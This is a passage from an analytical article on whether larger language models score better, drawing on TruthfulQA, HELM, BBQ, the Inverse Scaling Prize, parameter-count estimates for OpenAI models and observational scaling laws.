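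The models wrote full-sentence answers, which the researchers judged by hand. The setting was zero-shot, meaning that the prompt held no examples from the benchmark, although it did hold some unrelated trivia questions. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was a true answer. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative. The results for GPT-3 were as follows:

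| Size | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The share of true answers fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall. True but uninformative answers accounted for 22.8 points of the 350M model's truthfulness score and only 2.2 points of the 175B model's. Larger models gave more false answers, but the smaller models' higher scores did not reflect greater knowledge. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

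The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also made the decline steeper. They tested candidate questions on the 175B model and discarded those it consistently got right, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.378 for the smallest model, 0.258 for the 6.7B model and 0.284 for the 175B model. The score still falls from the smallest model to the largest, but it no longer falls between the 6.7B and 175B models.

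Two checks support the explanation that the models were imitating human misconceptions. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Larger models were also generally less truthful in EleutherAI's GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers had not used to choose the questions. Truthfulness fell from 43.6% at 125M parameters to 26.8% at 6B, though the 2.7B model did slightly better than the 1.3B model.

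Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and labelled the models with the same four sizes that Gao, in EleutherAI's *GPT3 model sizes*, inferred from test scores. Hilton, one of Lin's co-authors, worked at OpenAI, which makes the labels more credible than an outsider's guess.

The prompt affected the scores more than model size did. The 175B model gave 58.1% true answers with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers and 12.5% with one that encouraged false answers, a difference of 46 points. Under the default prompt, the smallest and largest models differed by 17 points.

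### HELM's result on TruthfulQA

In HELM, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% on TruthfulQA. Anthropic's 52B model came second with 36.2%, so the 175B davinci scored no higher than that. Liang and colleagues found the result especially interesting given earlier projections of future models' accuracy by Evans and others. They added that those projections were for a zero-shot setting, while HELM's prompts contained five worked examples.

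The examples matter because Lin and colleagues had not designed TruthfulQA for few-shot use and suspected that few-shot testing would overstate how truthful a model is in practice. Five solved questions may be enough to show a model that the popular answer is usually wrong. HELM also reported accuracy, whereas Lin and colleagues' main figures are the share of written answers that a human judged true. The 62.0% therefore can't be compared directly with the 20.4% in the table above.

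Within HELM, the prompts were the same for every model, so the lead of text-davinci-002 over davinci is real. But its meaning for a size trend depends entirely on the missing parameter count:

| Assumed size of text-davinci-002 | Compared with davinci | What the result would suggest if only size had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 13B | Smaller | Smaller models are more truthful |
| 175B | Equal | Nothing about size |
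| More than 175B | Larger | Larger models are more truthful |

Knowing the size of text-davinci-002 would not show how much size affected its score, because its newer base model and FeedME tuning could each have raised the score at any size. The questions also put davinci at a disadvantage, since more than half of them had been filtered using GPT-3 175B as the target model. A model with different pretraining would not necessarily fail on the same questions.

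Contamination of the pretraining data is a less likely cause. Lin and colleagues released TruthfulQA in September 2021, after the June 2021 cutoff that Microsoft gives for text-davinci-002's training data. OpenAI could still have included similar questions in the tuning, and outsiders had no way to check.

Anthropic's model, which placed second, scored higher than the much larger TNLG v2. This fits inverse scaling, but the two models also differ in tuning, so the result is equally hard to interpret.

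In an appendix, Lin and colleagues added results showing that tuning can change the direction of the trend. On a multiple-choice version of the test, InstructGPT and an earlier series of Anthropic models became more truthful again at large sizes. Anthropic had used context distillation, which trains a model to answer as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that step, its models showed the same inverse trend as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher also improved at large sizes, and Lin and colleagues link this to DeepMind's heavier filtering of pretraining data for high-quality sources.

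Scores rose slowly with model size. Lin and colleagues extended the InstructGPT trend in a straight line and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, against 95% for a human. They expected faster progress in practice and warned that three data points per model were too few for a strong conclusion. Text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% in HELM, and 10²⁰ parameters is more than 500 million times the number in davinci. Differences in training, prompts and scoring must account for most of the gap between 48% and 62.0%, whatever the size of text-davinci-002.

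### Social bias on BBQ

BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions come with an ambiguous context, a passage that doesn't contain enough information to answer them. The passage might be about an old and a young job applicant, and the question might be which one is bad with computers. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model's bias is in line with the stereotype if it tends to choose the old applicant, and in the opposite direction if it tends to choose the young one.

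Liang and colleagues found a "very striking relationship" between accuracy and bias. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose bias in ambiguous contexts matched social stereotypes. The table compares them with three others that help separate the effects of size and training.

| Model | Size | Post-training | Accuracy on BBQ | Bias in ambiguous contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Unknown | FeedME | 89.5% | Matches stereotypes |
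| T0++ | 11B | Training on 55 datasets | 48.4% | Matches stereotypes |
| TNLG v2 | 530B | None known | 44.9% | Matches stereotypes |
| T5 | 11B | None known | 40% at most | Opposite |
| TNLG v2 | 6.7B | None known | 40% at most | Opposite |
| Anthropic's model | 52B | RLHF | 40% at most | Opposite |

T0++ is evidence against reading this result as a warning about large models. It has 11B parameters, and HELM includes 13 models with listed sizes between 11B and 530B that all have a bias in the opposite direction. Anyone who assumed that text-davinci-002 had 175B parameters could have read the result as such a warning, since TNLG v2 is the largest model in the study.

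The pattern also fails whether text-davinci-002 has 175B parameters or 13B. At 175B it would be the same size as davinci and OPT, and at 13B it would be close to Cohere's 13.1B model, but all three of those models showed bias in the opposite direction.

Size may still have affected bias in one family. The two TNLG v2 models are meant to differ only in size, and only the larger one had a bias that matched stereotypes. But the direction of bias also changed when BigScience trained T5 further to produce T0++, which is the same size. Tuning does not always have this effect, and Anthropic's model is one exception.

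The three models at the top all did clearly better than guessing. BBQ offers three answers per question, so a model that guesses gets about 33%, and no other model exceeded 40%. A model has to understand a question before it can apply a stereotype to it. For models close to guessing, the direction of the bias may reflect something as trivial as a preference for the first answer listed. If the direction were unrelated to accuracy, there would be a 1 in 3,276 chance that the three models that matched stereotypes were also the three most accurate of the 28 text models. Liang and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence.

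The direction of a bias also does not show how large it is. Text-davinci-002 answered only 10.5% of the questions wrongly, so its stereotyped answers can make up at most about a tenth of the total. T0++ and TNLG v2 answered far more questions wrongly, so they could have given many more stereotyped answers.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) cites results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, in which bias did increase with model size in ambiguous contexts, including those in BBQ. HELM's finding neither confirms nor refutes this, because the models at the top differ in too many ways besides size.

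### How the Inverse Scaling Prize placed OpenAI's models

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. According to the announcement *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, it lasted from 27 June to 27 October 2022, ending shortly before HELM appeared. The organisers hoped to find cases in which training encourages behaviour that conflicts with human preferences. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but no first or second prizes, partly because the tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world harm.

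Contestants had to show a downward trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organisers repeated the tests on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not access. The entry requirements therefore depended on the sizes of OpenAI's API models.

McKenzie and colleagues put training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in pretraining, on the horizontal axis of their charts. They considered it a better guide to performance than parameter count. A common approximation of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a 175B model and 300 billion tokens, this gives 315 × 10²¹, close to the 314 × 10²¹ that they took from the GPT-3 paper. Undisclosed sizes are still a problem with a compute axis, because the compute figure for an API model depends on knowing which GPT-3 model it is.

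They gave OpenAI's base models and FeedME models identical positions:

| Base model | FeedME model | Size listed for both | Compute listed for both (10²¹ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | text-ada-001 | 350M | 0.641 |
| babbage | text-babbage-001 | 1.3B | 2.38 |
| curie | text-curie-001 | 6.7B | 12.0 |
| davinci | text-davinci-001 | 175B | 314 |

McKenzie and colleagues printed these sizes without an asterisk or any warning that OpenAI had not confirmed them for the API products. But they listed GPT-4's size and compute as "Unknown" and plotted its results as separate markers at the edge of the charts.

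The uncertainty they discussed concerned compute. They left out the compute used for fine-tuning because it is hard to estimate and only a small fraction of the total. They also warned that comparing model families by compute can be misleading, since developers train models of the same size on different amounts of data.

The lack of confirmed model sizes does little harm to most of McKenzie and colleagues' conclusions, because the order of the models within a series would stay the same. If curie had 13B parameters instead of 6.7B, its point would move from 12 to about 23 × 10²¹ FLOPs, still far below davinci. They also used text-davinci-001 instead of text-davinci-002, so at the top tier they could compare davinci with its tuned version.

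### A task on which tuning reversed the trend

The two OpenAI series diverged on NeQA, a set of 300 questions made by inserting "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models guess and get about half right. Somewhat better models connect "beagle" with "dog" but miss the negation, so they do worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question without the "not" a distractor task.

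The base GPT-3 models got worse at negation as size increased, and fell below chance beyond roughly 10²² FLOPs, a range that includes only curie and davinci. The tuned FeedME models also got worse at first but recovered at larger sizes. Each series has only four models, so this U shape is based on very few points. Still, the two charts suggest different effects of size, although they plot the models at the same horizontal positions.

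This is a more serious problem than a constant advantage from tuning. The earlier formula for a size trend added a fixed number of points, c, to every tuned model. A result like NeQA's requires a further term:

score = a + b · log N + c · T + d · T · log N + error,

where T is again 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. The slope is b for base models and b + d for tuned ones. If b is negative and d is larger than b in absolute terms, the two groups have opposite trends. (A straight line can describe only the upper part of a U.) A single line through both groups would then have a slope that depends mainly on how many tuned models the sample happens to include.

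Repetitive Algebra produced a similar split. Its prompt contains nine solved problems with the same answer as the test problem, followed by one with a different answer. The larger base models tended to copy the most recent answer and did worse, while performance in the FeedME series mostly either improved with size or fell and then recovered.

Tuning did not always help. The Resisting Correction task requires a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and this tendency was stronger in the FeedME series than in the base series. In the *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* announcement, the contestants who designed the task called the tuned models InstructGPT and suspected that RLHF made the problem worse. OpenAI's index lists FeedME as the tuning method for text-davinci-001, so that series is poor evidence about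 RLHF. Anthropic's RLHF models showed the same effect and are better evidence for the suspicion.

Even if the size and training of every model were known, it would not be safe to assume that a trend continues in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, which go up to 540B parameters and used about five times as much training compute as the largest models in the contest submissions. On six of the tasks, performance first fell with size and then rose. McKenzie and colleagues count seven such tasks and point out that on three of them, including NeQA and Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest.

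## How the size findings fared against later models and estimates

From 2023, outsiders obtained better evidence about the sizes of some OpenAI models, but most of it was not about text-davinci-002. Developers also released small models that scored higher than most of the large ones HELM had tested in 2022, which challenged HELM's claim that the accurate models all had at least 50B parameters.

### The widths recovered in 2024

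Outsiders had inferred the widths of OpenAI's completion models from the embedding models sold under the same tier names. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the widths of five OpenAI models directly through the API. OpenAI approved the tests beforehand and later confirmed all five widths.

| Model | Width | In HELM in 2022? |
|---|---|---|
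| ada | 1,024 | Yes |
| babbage | 2,048 | Yes |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | No |

The widths of ada and babbage equal those of the embedding models in their tiers and those of the 350M and 1.3B models in the GPT-3 paper. The inference from embedding models was therefore right in both tiers that someone has checked. That makes it more believable for curie and davinci, which Carlini and colleagues did not test. The parameter counts still depend on the layer counts in the GPT-3 paper, because OpenAI confirmed only the widths.

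Carlini and colleagues did not test text-davinci-002 either. They chose from the models on sale on 1 January 2024, three days before OpenAI was due to retire text-davinci-002, and tested only those for which they could get permission in time. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, measured the width of the January 2024 version of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit, since faulty outputs could only raise the figure, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two. Most known transformers of that width have about 7B parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number to process each token. Its total could be much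 higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The argument that the width should be a power of two is weak for OpenAI, whose davinci embedding model and babbage-002 have widths of 12,288 and 1,536, neither of which is a power of two. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without assuming that any outputs were faulty. With 32 layers, the formula from Kaplan and colleagues gives 8.2B parameters for that width and 6.4B for 4,096. The number of layers is also a guess, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that the width alone does not determine the parameter count.

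Applying the 7B estimate to text-davinci-002 would be a mistake. *Models*, a later list of the models in HELM from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes early versions of gpt-3.5-turbo as siblings of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had derived from text-davinci-002. But sibling models can differ in size, and OpenAI could have trained a smaller model to do similar work. The list gives no size for text-davinci-002.

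### The 20B figure for ChatGPT

In October 2023, *CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper on generating computer code, gave a different size for gpt-3.5-turbo, listing the model behind ChatGPT at 20B parameters. The paper's main claim was that a model with 75M parameters could match systems with 350M to 175B, so sizes mattered to its argument.

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so readers could easily have taken the figure for inside information. Singh and colleagues withdrew the preprint four days after posting it. In their notice, they called the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" from an online article they had not cited, and said they had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

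The 20B figure therefore adds nothing to the estimate by Finlayson and colleagues. Both numbers could describe a mixture-of-experts model with 7B active parameters and 20B in total, but that possibility does not make either of them correct.

### A smaller model under the davinci name

The assumption that text-davinci-002 had 175B parameters rested mainly on its tier name. OpenAI's later products show that a tier name could stay in use even when the model no longer had the size customers associated with that name.

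Microsoft's catalogue of OpenAI models describes davinci-002, the 2023 replacement for curie and davinci, as "a smaller, faster model" but doesn't give a parameter count. Its training data runs to September 2021, almost two years later than davinci's, and it accepts 16,384 tokens instead of 2,048. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens for it, a tenth of davinci's 2022 price and the same as curie's. Price is a poor measure of size, but the discount would be hard to explain if davinci-002 had the 175B parameters associated with the name "davinci".

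The new babbage-002 also departed from the old sizes, with a width of 1,536 compared with babbage's 2,048. If it has 24 layers, as babbage is thought to, the formula gives 0.68B parameters before the token table, a little more than half of babbage's 1.21B. It would need about 43 layers to match that count. The embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 also returns vectors of 1,536 numbers, so OpenAI may have built both on the same base model, though the match could be a coincidence.

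OpenAI planned to switch customers to the new base models automatically on 4 January 2024. An application that requested "davinci" would then receive davinci-002. Anyone who repeated a 2022 test with the same model name after that date would have tested a smaller model with different training. Customers of text-davinci-002 had to switch manually to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI said it had trained similarly to text-davinci-003.

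None of this proves that text-davinci-002 was smaller than davinci. OpenAI released davinci-002 more than a year after text-davinci-002 and may have changed its naming practice in between. But text-davinci-002, like davinci-002, had newer training data and a longer context window than its predecessor, and davinci-002 was also smaller than its predecessor.

### Small models and the 50B mark

In HELM's 2022 results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam test, Anthropic's 52B model scored 49.8%, the highest of any model of known size, and text-davinci-002 scored 57.0%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports scores for newer models, which the HELM team measured itself. Its table covers 15 models that use all their parameters for every token.

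| Family | 2.7B to 8B | 13B to 14B | 32B to 34B | 70B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 29.5% | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 45.8% | 55.4% | – | 69.5% |
| Mistral | 56.6% | – | – | – |
| Phi-2 | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 | 62.6% | 68.6% | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| Yi | 64.0% | – | 76.2% | – |
| Gemma | 66.1% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 | 66.8% | – | – | 79.3% |

Twelve of these models have fewer than 50B parameters, and ten of the twelve scored above 49.8%. The smallest, Microsoft's Phi-2, has 2.7B parameters, about a twentieth as many as Anthropic's model.

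The scores from 2022 and 2024 are not strictly comparable. HELM originally used five of MMLU's 57 subjects, while the newer leaderboard covers all of them, so a difference of a few points, such as Phi-2's narrow lead over text-davinci-002, may only reflect the choice of subjects. That is a much less convincing explanation for Llama 3 8B's 17-point lead over Anthropic's 52B model.

Training data may have helped some small models more on MMLU than on other tests. Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text and on websites it had selected for educational value, which is good preparation for exam questions. MMLU had also been public since 2020, so newer training collections could have included its questions.

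The original claim concerned win rates over 16 scenarios, which a single scenario can't reproduce. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a shorter version of the benchmark, tested text-davinci-002 alongside Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. But its win rates can't be compared with the 55% mark from 2022, because its scenarios differ from the original ones (it adds translation, for example) and it includes neither davinci nor TNLG v2.

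The MMLU results refute the claim if it means that a model needs about 50B parameters to be accurate. The claim can still be correct as a description of the models available in 2022, when developers had not yet released small models this good.

HELM's other two size claims fared better. In all four families with more than one model in the table, every larger model scored higher. Across families, size was again a poor guide to a model's score on a single scenario. The seven models with 6B to 8B parameters scored from 29.5% to 66.8%. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from 7B to 70B within Llama 2 (24 points) or from 7B to 72B within Qwen1.5 (15 points).

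Larger models still tended to score higher across families. Spearman's rank correlation between size and MMLU score for these 15 models is about 0.77, close to the 0.80 between size and win rate in 2022, but the two figures measure different things, so their closeness proves little. The top four models in the newer ranking all have more than 30B parameters.

### What longer training did to parameter count

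The early scaling work had shown how loss falls with parameter count when data are not a limit. A later form of the law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, includes both quantities:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding parameters reduces the first term, and training on more text reduces the second. If developers train all their models on a similar amount of text, as OpenAI did for the GPT-3 paper, the second term is nearly constant and the ranking by size is also a ranking by loss. Once the amount of text varies widely, a small model can have a lower loss than a large one.

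Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, according to Stanford CRFM's model list. The table estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It uses 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, so its compute figures for those models are slightly low.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (10²¹ FLOPs) | MMLU |
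|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (175B) | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 315 | 49.8% at most, in 2022 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 84 | 45.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 840 | 69.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 720 | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 6,300 | 79.3% |

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of davinci's parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train. Its training compute and score are both close to those of Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. On a chart of scores against size, these two models would look like strong evidence that size hardly matters, because the chart would not show that they were trained with similar compute.

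Compute may not explain all of the 21-point difference between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B either, because Meta may also have improved its data between the two releases.

In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) explains why developers moved in this direction. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law implied that a given amount of compute was better used on a smaller model and more text than earlier work had recommended. Demand for chatbots grew rapidly after ChatGPT's release, and the cost of running a model became more important. A small model costs less per query, so a company with many customers can save money by training one for longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense. Developers also used distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one. This further weakens the link between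 size and score, because the small model can benefit from the large model's training.

Erdil estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200B parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400B, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He inferred the first two mainly from prices and response speeds, using a model of what such systems cost to run on current chips. He says his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even that margin may be too narrow, since the same kind of evidence in 2022 would have made davinci look smaller than Anthropic's 52B model. OpenAI left GPT-4's size out of its technical report, so there is no official number to compare the others with.

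Erdil's conclusion that leading models had shrunk has better support from models with published sizes. At the end of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70B parameters, did better on a combined set of benchmarks than the original GPT-4. Erdil did not expect the shrinking to continue, and gave a probability of about 80% that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total parameters or only those active for any given token, so a cross-family size trend that includes such models needs a stated choice between the two counts. Snowflake's Arctic has 480B parameters in total and 17B active. In HELM's 2022 table, the total would place it near TNLG v2 and the active count would place it level with J1-Grande. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B has 141B parameters in total and 39B active. It scored 77.8% on MMLU, about the same as Qwen1.5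 72B, whose size lies between those two numbers.

### Comparing models whose developers disclose less

OpenAI has become less open about size since it published the GPT-3 paper. Stanford CRFM's model list, which runs to spring 2024, includes 26 OpenAI text models but gives parameter counts for only five, GPT-2 and the four original GPT-3 models. It gives sizes for all 15 of Meta's models, whose weights are available to outsiders, but for none of Google's Gemini models or Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 models.

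An old size can also be listed for a new product. The list uses the same words for Claude v1.3 and the Anthropic model that HELM tested in 2022, describing each as a 52B model trained with RLHF, and it cites a paper for both. Anthropic may have kept the same size, but the description could also have come from the earlier entry.

Many researchers responded by comparing models on training compute, as the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had done. Compute accounts for longer training, but outsiders cannot calculate it for a model of undisclosed size, and it does not reflect differences in data quality or training method.

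Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed comparing models by their scores on standard benchmarks instead. They assume that a few underlying capabilities determine performance on most tasks, and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. The method has five steps:

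1. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a programming test called HumanEval.
2. They used principal component analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of it, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Each model m then has three capability values, written together as S_m.
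3. They checked how these values relate to compute within each family f, and found a nearly straight line, S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f. Here C_m is the model's training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for the family.
4. For a new task, they fitted the accuracy Y_m as Y_m ≈ h · σ(P_m), with P_m = β · S_m + α. The S-shaped function σ is the one in the reward model's loss, and h is a constant between 0.8 and 1. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family.
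5. To make P_m easier to interpret, they converted it into the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to reach the same value.

A single line through all of HELM's models assumes that an increase in size or compute has the same effect in every family. In the third step, Ruan and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving each family its own starting point and slope, so better data or longer training in one family need not distort the trend in another.

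#### Models of unknown compute

The fourth step uses only benchmark scores, so a model can take part even if its developer has disclosed nothing about its size or training. The fifth needs compute figures only for Llama 2, which Meta has published. For that family, the researchers fit a line P = w · log C + b and solve it for C:

log C̄_m = (P_m − b)/w.

C̄_m is the model's Llama 2 equivalent compute. As an invented example, suppose w is 2 and b is −46, with logarithms to base 10. A model of unknown size whose benchmark scores give P = 1 has a predicted accuracy of 73% if h is 1. Its log C̄ is (1 + 46)/2, or 23.5, so its equivalent compute is about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

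That number is not an estimate of how much compute the developer used. A company with excellent data might have needed a third as much, and an inefficient one three times as much. The number also can't be used to derive a parameter count, because many combinations of N and D give the same compute.

#### How well the predictions held up

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the results of stronger ones. Their standard set-up used 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B for fitting and the other 30 for testing. The targets included four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported abrupt jumps in performance at large scale, such as multiplying two-digit numbers and unscrambling words. With so many models plotted, the jumps appeared as steep but smooth curves. The capability values predicted the stronger models' results much more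 accurately than training compute or parameter count did.

Liang and colleagues lacked the data to check whether accuracy follows compute more clearly than it follows size. Ruan and colleagues had more data and still found raw compute a poor basis for prediction across model families. They suggest that the same amount of compute produces different levels of capability in different families.

They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models, because the researchers could not have fitted the formulas to models that did not yet exist.

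The evidence is thinner for models whose developers had not disclosed their compute. Ruan and colleagues predicted how tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, would score on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. The predictions were accurate for both GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and for GPT-4 on the other, but these are only three held-out results.

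The approach also depends on sound benchmarks. If a developer has trained a model on the test questions, the model's capability values will be too high, and so will the predictions for other tasks. The main analysis covers only base models because instruction tuning would have complicated it, but a separate analysis of tuned models gave similar results.

HELM's scores appear to have the same simple structure. Ruan and colleagues cite Burnell and colleagues, who found that three factors account for 82% of the variation on HELM. A few numbers would then summarize much of what the 16 scenarios measure about a model, without reference to its size.

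HELM includes scores for text-davinci-002 on MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, four of the eight benchmarks the method uses. With scores on the other four, and prompts that matched those used for the newer models, researchers could have worked out its Llama 2 equivalent and compared it with models of any size without knowing how large it was.
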